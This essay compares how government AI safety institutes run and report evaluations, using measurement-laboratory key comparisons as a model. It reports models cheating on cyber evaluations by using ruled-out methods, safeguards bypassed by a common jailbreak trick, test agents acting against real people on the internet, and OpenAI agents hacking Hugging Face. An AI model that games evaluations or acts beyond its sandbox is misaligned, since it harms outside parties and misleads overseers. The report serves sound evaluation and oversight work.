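Separation alone is a weak explanation for how well these institutes have done, because institutes inside other organisations also started well. Singapore based its institute on an existing university centre, which by 2024 had tested whether a leading model's safeguards could be bypassed. The American institute, housed in the standards agency NIST, recruited Christiano quickly. It has had much less money than the British institute from the start, which could explain any difference in their later work at least as well as its place in NIST.

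Money alone was not enough for the AI Office either, which began with €46.5 million, a large sum for a new unit, and still hired slowly. Part of this money had to pay for regulation rather than testing, but the delay in filling senior scientific posts suggests that its recruitment was also less flexible than the British institute's. Being a separate office therefore probably helped the British institute mainly by letting it hire quickly and differently from the rest of government, a freedom that another host could also allow.

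Political support made the institute's funding and freedom possible. CFG attributed the British institute's early pace partly to strong backing from Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister in 2023. Labour governments have since kept the institute and increased its funding, so its survival has not depended on one leader or party. It has not yet faced a prime minister who wanted it to be quiet, and it would have no legal protection if it did.

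Giving the US centre as much money as the British institute, while keeping it in NIST, would help distinguish these causes. If the centre then matched the institute's access and testing, a separate office would look unnecessary. If it still lagged, its host and its political leaders would be more likely explanations.

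## Comparing the rigour of evaluations across institutes

AI institutes still lack a formal procedure like the one national measurement laboratories use to check each other's results. In October 1999, the heads of these laboratories in 38 countries signed an arrangement to recognise each other's standards and calibration certificates. To support it, groups of laboratories measure the same object or quantity in exercises called key comparisons. Experts from other laboratories also review each laboratory's procedures and its claims about how accurately it can measure. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures publishes the comparisons and the accepted claims in a database.

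The rules make it hard to hide a poor result. Laboratories submit their measurements before they see anyone else's. If a measurement looks wrong, the organiser asks the laboratory to check for numerical errors, without revealing the size or direction of the discrepancy. Once everyone has seen the results, a laboratory can withdraw its own only if the others agree that something, such as damage to the object being measured, made the comparison invalid.

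Laboratories often use this score to decide whether a result agrees with the reference:

*E* = (*x* − *r*) / √(*U*² + *V*²),

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *r* is the reference result, and *U* and *V* are their expanded uncertainties, the margins that should contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. The results agree if *E* lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose the reference result for an AI model is that it passes 35 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, give or take 5 points. An institute that reports 42 ± 6 per cent has *E* = 7/√(36 + 25), or about 0.9, so it agrees with the reference. One that reports 48 ± 6 per cent has *E* = 13/√61, or about 1.7, so it does not. But an institute that reported 48 ± 15 per cent would score about 0.8 and pass only because its margin is so wide, so reviewers also check claims about uncertainty. An evaluator needs about 260 independent attempts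 to get a margin as small as 6 points at a pass rate of 42 per cent, whereas AI institutes have made ten or twelve in their hardest published tests.

### Joint tests by the AI institutes

The international network of AI institutes took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in February 2026, according to Murakami. By then its members had completed three joint exercises.

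The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, in November 2024. It covered the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1, its abilities in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it was given.

Singapore led the next exercise, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants tested two models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past the models' safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI judges about whether an answer was acceptable, so the scores depended on the choice of judge.

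The third exercise, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) described in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. Its main purpose was to improve testing methods rather than to rank models.

None of these exercises worked like a key comparison. In the multilingual test, institutes mostly handled their own languages, so a difference between the Korean and French scores could have come from the model, the translation or the people marking the answers. For their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, UK AISI and the American CAISI published only one set of figures, so readers can't tell whether a ministry's evaluators and a standards agency's evaluators got the same answer.

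### How the method changes the score

Evaluators limit how much computing power a model can use on a task, usually by capping the number of tokens (pieces of text) it can read and write. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising these caps changed the measured capability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. Two equally careful institutes that set different limits would therefore report different results for the same model.

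Cheating also affects scores. The institute found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Suppose a model passes 42 per cent of its tasks, but in a sixth of those passes it found the answer using a method the designers had meant to rule out. An institute that counted every pass would report 42 per cent, and one that excluded the cheating would report 35 per cent.

Scores also depend on the set of tasks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had a success rate of 73 per cent on expert-level hacking challenges. At the end of that month, the institute reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4 per cent of the hardest tasks, ahead of Mythos on 68.6 per cent. The two reports may have used different tasks. A reader who compared GPT-5.5's score with the earlier figure for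 Mythos would have ranked Mythos higher.

With so few attempts, results can also differ by chance. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and that a newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May. The rough 95 per cent margins are 28 and 30 percentage points, which gives *E* = 30/√(28² + 30²), or about 0.7. By the standard of a measurement laboratory, the two results agree, even though one success rate is double the other. There was better evidence of improvement on a second simulated network, which no model had completed before and the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

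### Why AI has no agreed reference value

Institutes' scores for the same model are hard to compare because they depend on each evaluator's prompts, software tools and token limit. A skilled evaluator can nearly always raise a model's score. Developers also change their models often, so institutes that test a month apart may be testing different versions.

Some physical measurements also mean little without the procedure used to make them. Engineers measure a metal's Rockwell hardness, for example, by pressing a point of a set shape into it with a set force. AI institutes could likewise agree on a model version, a list of tasks, a token limit and scoring rules, and then treat the median of their results as the reference. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would suit this best because its developer could not change it during the comparison.

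If the institutes' results agreed, that would show they could run the same test in the same way, but not that the test measured danger, since they could all share a mistake. Japan's evaluation tool, for example, reuses existing software such as Inspect, the British institute's free testing program. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but a fault in it could give several institutes the same wrong result.

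Institutes also need to agree on how much danger is acceptable. The Japanese institute set up a task force with companies including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Microsoft, and the task force tried out the institute's evaluation tool. Its report, AISI Japan's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026), concluded that clear thresholds did not yet exist, which left practitioners unsure of their decisions. A company that helps set those thresholds may later have to meet them, as members of telecom standards bodies do.

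### Three recent evaluations side by side

In April 2026, the British institute, AISI, reported on Mythos Preview's attempts at a 32-step attack to take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. AISI warned that the network was easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The model also failed on a second network, which simulated industrial equipment. AISI noted that this failure was weak evidence of how well the model could attack such equipment, since it had got stuck on ordinary computers before reaching it.

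The American and British institutes used The Last Ones again in July to test Kimi K3. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. The institutes also gave it 41 tasks from a public test by Carnegie Mellon University, in which a model must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's software into a working attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

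By autumn The Last Ones was too easy for the best models. The British institute spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's builders did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 attempts. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate is at least 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 finished runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

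The table compares the three evaluations. A dash means that the published accounts used here do not provide the information.

| Question | Mythos Preview, UK (April 2026) | Kimi K3, UK and US (July 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra, UK (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard did evaluators try to draw out ability? | Up to 100m tokens on the network; the model was still improving at the limit | Up to 100m tokens on the network; fewer tests than usual because of how the model was hosted | Cyber safeguards off; a typical successful run took 15.4 hours |
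| Is there a human baseline? | Estimate of 20 hours for an expert | Same estimate | — |
| How many runs? | 10 on the network; 5 on average on shorter tasks | 10 on the network | 12 |
| How did they state uncertainty? | Lowest and highest results | 95% confidence intervals on the browser tasks | Individual successes, median time and cost |
| Did they disclose errors? | — | — | Yes, a set-up error |
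| What can others reuse? | A paper describing the network | The public browser tasks | A technical report |
| Did the developer review the findings first? | — | — | — |

All three evaluations are fairly rigorous about effort and limits but weaker on human performance. The 20-hour figure is an estimate, and evaluators would learn more by timing several experts on the same network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months people spent on Zero Energy went into building the test. Some coverage had compared that time with the model's fastest run at passing it, which took just over five hours.

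The confidence intervals in the Kimi K3 report are more useful than the ranges in the Mythos report. A confidence interval narrows as evaluators add attempts and learn more, while a range from the lowest to the highest result tends to widen. NIST is credited with the charts that contain the intervals, which fits the prediction that a standards agency would be careful about uncertainty. But the British institute has also published several statistical methods, including a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. It evidently had the skill to report intervals in April and chose a simpler chart.

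The British institute has been unusually open about its mistakes. A set-up error in the Zero Energy test gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, as if they were attackers who already had a foothold in the company. The result is therefore better evidence that the models could move through a protected network than that they could break into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two abilities separately.

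AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed a more serious failure, the testing accident of summer 2026. The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute published its account a week later. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). None of the other institutes discussed here has published a comparable account of its own errors, but they may have run fewer tests.

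The Japanese and Korean publications are harder to judge by the same checklist. The Japanese task force's report covers methods and gives no model scores. The Korean institute and Singapore published their joint results without naming the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same models or compare the results with those of other institutes.

### What access agreements allow

Most institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and the terms are seldom public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers usually grant access to private information through individually negotiated contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

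Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to tell readers how much an assessment proves. Assessors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet technically feasible. A government institute could state its level at the start of each report, which would help readers more than a general claim to be independent.

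Institutes often have little time for testing. The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November 2026, before the model's release. That was enough for 12 runs, presumably several at once, but it left little time to correct a set-up error and start again. OpenAI published its own safety document for the model on 17 November, and the institute published its results on 1 December, after the release.

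Evaluators also need the right version of a model. For Zero Energy, the British institute had versions of OpenAI's models without the cyber safeguards in the public versions, so it could measure what the models could do instead of how often they refused. An institute with access only to the public version might mistake refusals for a lack of ability.

METR's investigation of OpenAI shows how much an outside investigation can depend on the developer's goodwill. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, sent three people to OpenAI's offices to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that the visit was due to last two days. After METR raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all, and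 METR thought the extra data greatly strengthened its report. But OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and excluded its own response to the attack. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

METR's report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted. Government institutes could include a similar statement with almost no effort. It would reveal no secrets, but readers would know whether a developer had cut something important.

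Little is known about how far developers can veto an institute's findings. The Korean institute has said openly that companies may refuse publication. The GPT-6.2 Astra report is weak evidence that developers cannot veto the British institute's findings, because OpenAI had already given the model its highest rating for cyber risk, and the institute's results supported that rating. A published finding that a developer had underestimated a risk would be much stronger evidence.

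*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with privileges like those of employees. The paper identifies a risk of capture in this arrangement and describes early tensions over who may publish what. Huawei's evaluators in Britain also worked inside the company, but a government-led board controlled publication.

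### Domestic and foreign models

The US centre has changed how it treats American models, although NIST has housed it throughout. In November and December 2024, the American and British institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both carried out before release. Since the centre was renamed in June 2025, its known public evaluations have focused on Chinese models. NIST's position as host cannot explain this shift, but the centre's political leaders and mandate also changed.

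Lack of access does not fully explain it either. In April 2026 the centre was one of the few US agencies that could use Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The British institute published its evaluation of the model that month, but the centre did not. The reported order to pause public reports did not come until June. The centre may have had a stricter contract with Anthropic, too little money for a full test, or no wish to publish one.

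The centre's choice of tests has also reflected government policy. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When evaluators used a common trick to get past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This is a useful safety finding, and the centre gave results for both countries' models. But the centre also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, which the White House's AI plan had asked it to study that July. Even a carefully run test designed around one country's propaganda will probably find more of it in that country's models.

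The joint report on Kimi K3 has a less obvious imbalance. The institutes found that the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but they tested the closed American models with safeguards switched off. This is a fair way to compare ability, though it does not show whether the American models' safeguards would have prevented such attempts. Testing every model both with and without its safeguards would allow a comparison of both ability and safeguards.

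The centre's main conclusion about Chinese models has outside support. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two newer Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that this gap had narrowed from six to ten months in 2025. Britain has less reason to want American companies to look good, so the centre is unlikely to have invented the gap.

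Britain has few frontier AI developers of its own, so its institute has had little chance to favour a domestic one. The closest to a domestic developer is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned, and which has a research agreement with the institute. Up to late October 2026, the titles of the institute's blog posts named models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese companies but none from Google. This is a reason to ask about Google's models, but it does not prove leniency, because broader studies often include models that their titles do not mention.

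A joint exercise could test for favouritism directly. Several institutes would examine the same models, including some from each participant's own country. For each institute, an organiser would then calculate

*h* = (*d* − *d*₀) − (*f* − *f*₀),

where *d* and *f* are the rates of serious failures it finds in domestic and foreign models, and *d*₀ and *f*₀ are the median rates that the other institutes find in the same models. Suppose an institute finds failures in 20 per cent of tests on domestic models, where the others find 30 per cent, and in 38 per cent of tests on foreign models, where the others find 40 per cent. Then *h* = −10 − (−2) = −8 points. The institute is slightly lenient towards everyone but much more lenient at home. If institutes with promotional hosts had lower values of *h* than the rest, this would be direct evidence that the host matters. Evaluators who know their own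 country's language well might find more failures at home, however, which would hide some favouritism.

### Separating the host from money, age, skill and access

Of the bodies compared here, the Japanese and Korean institutes have the most similar hosts. By April 2026 only the Korean institute had tested many models, although it is younger and reportedly has less money. Their governments' instructions probably explain the difference, since Murakami's presentation describes the ability to evaluate models in-house as a new aim for the Japanese institute. The type of host, age and money do not explain it, though most of the Japanese institute's extra money is recent and may not have had time to affect its work.

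Britain's institute moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office between its reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra, so its work can be compared before and after the move. The later test used a harder network and slightly more runs, and the institute openly reported an error. Moving closer to the Prime Minister therefore did not visibly make its work less rigorous. But much of the team's method predates the move, and two reports on cyberattacks are weak evidence about its work on other subjects.

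The effects of experience and funding on rigour are hard to separate. By the end of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had, by its own account, studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. It had also built its own software, simulated networks and statistical methods. The US centre is almost as old but has a much smaller budget. The two worked together on the Kimi K3 assessment and met the same standard, so a standards agency can take part in rigorous testing. Because they published a single result, outsiders cannot tell how much of the work each did or whether the US centre could have done it alone.

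Which models an institute can test depends most clearly on access, which the host only partly affects. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to both the British institute, which was in a ministry, and the US centre, which was in a standards agency. Whether the public then learned anything depended on the terms of access, the resources for testing and the permission to publish. A host or its political superiors can control permission to publish without changing any measurements, so two institutes could score equally well in a key comparison and still differ greatly in what they tell the public.
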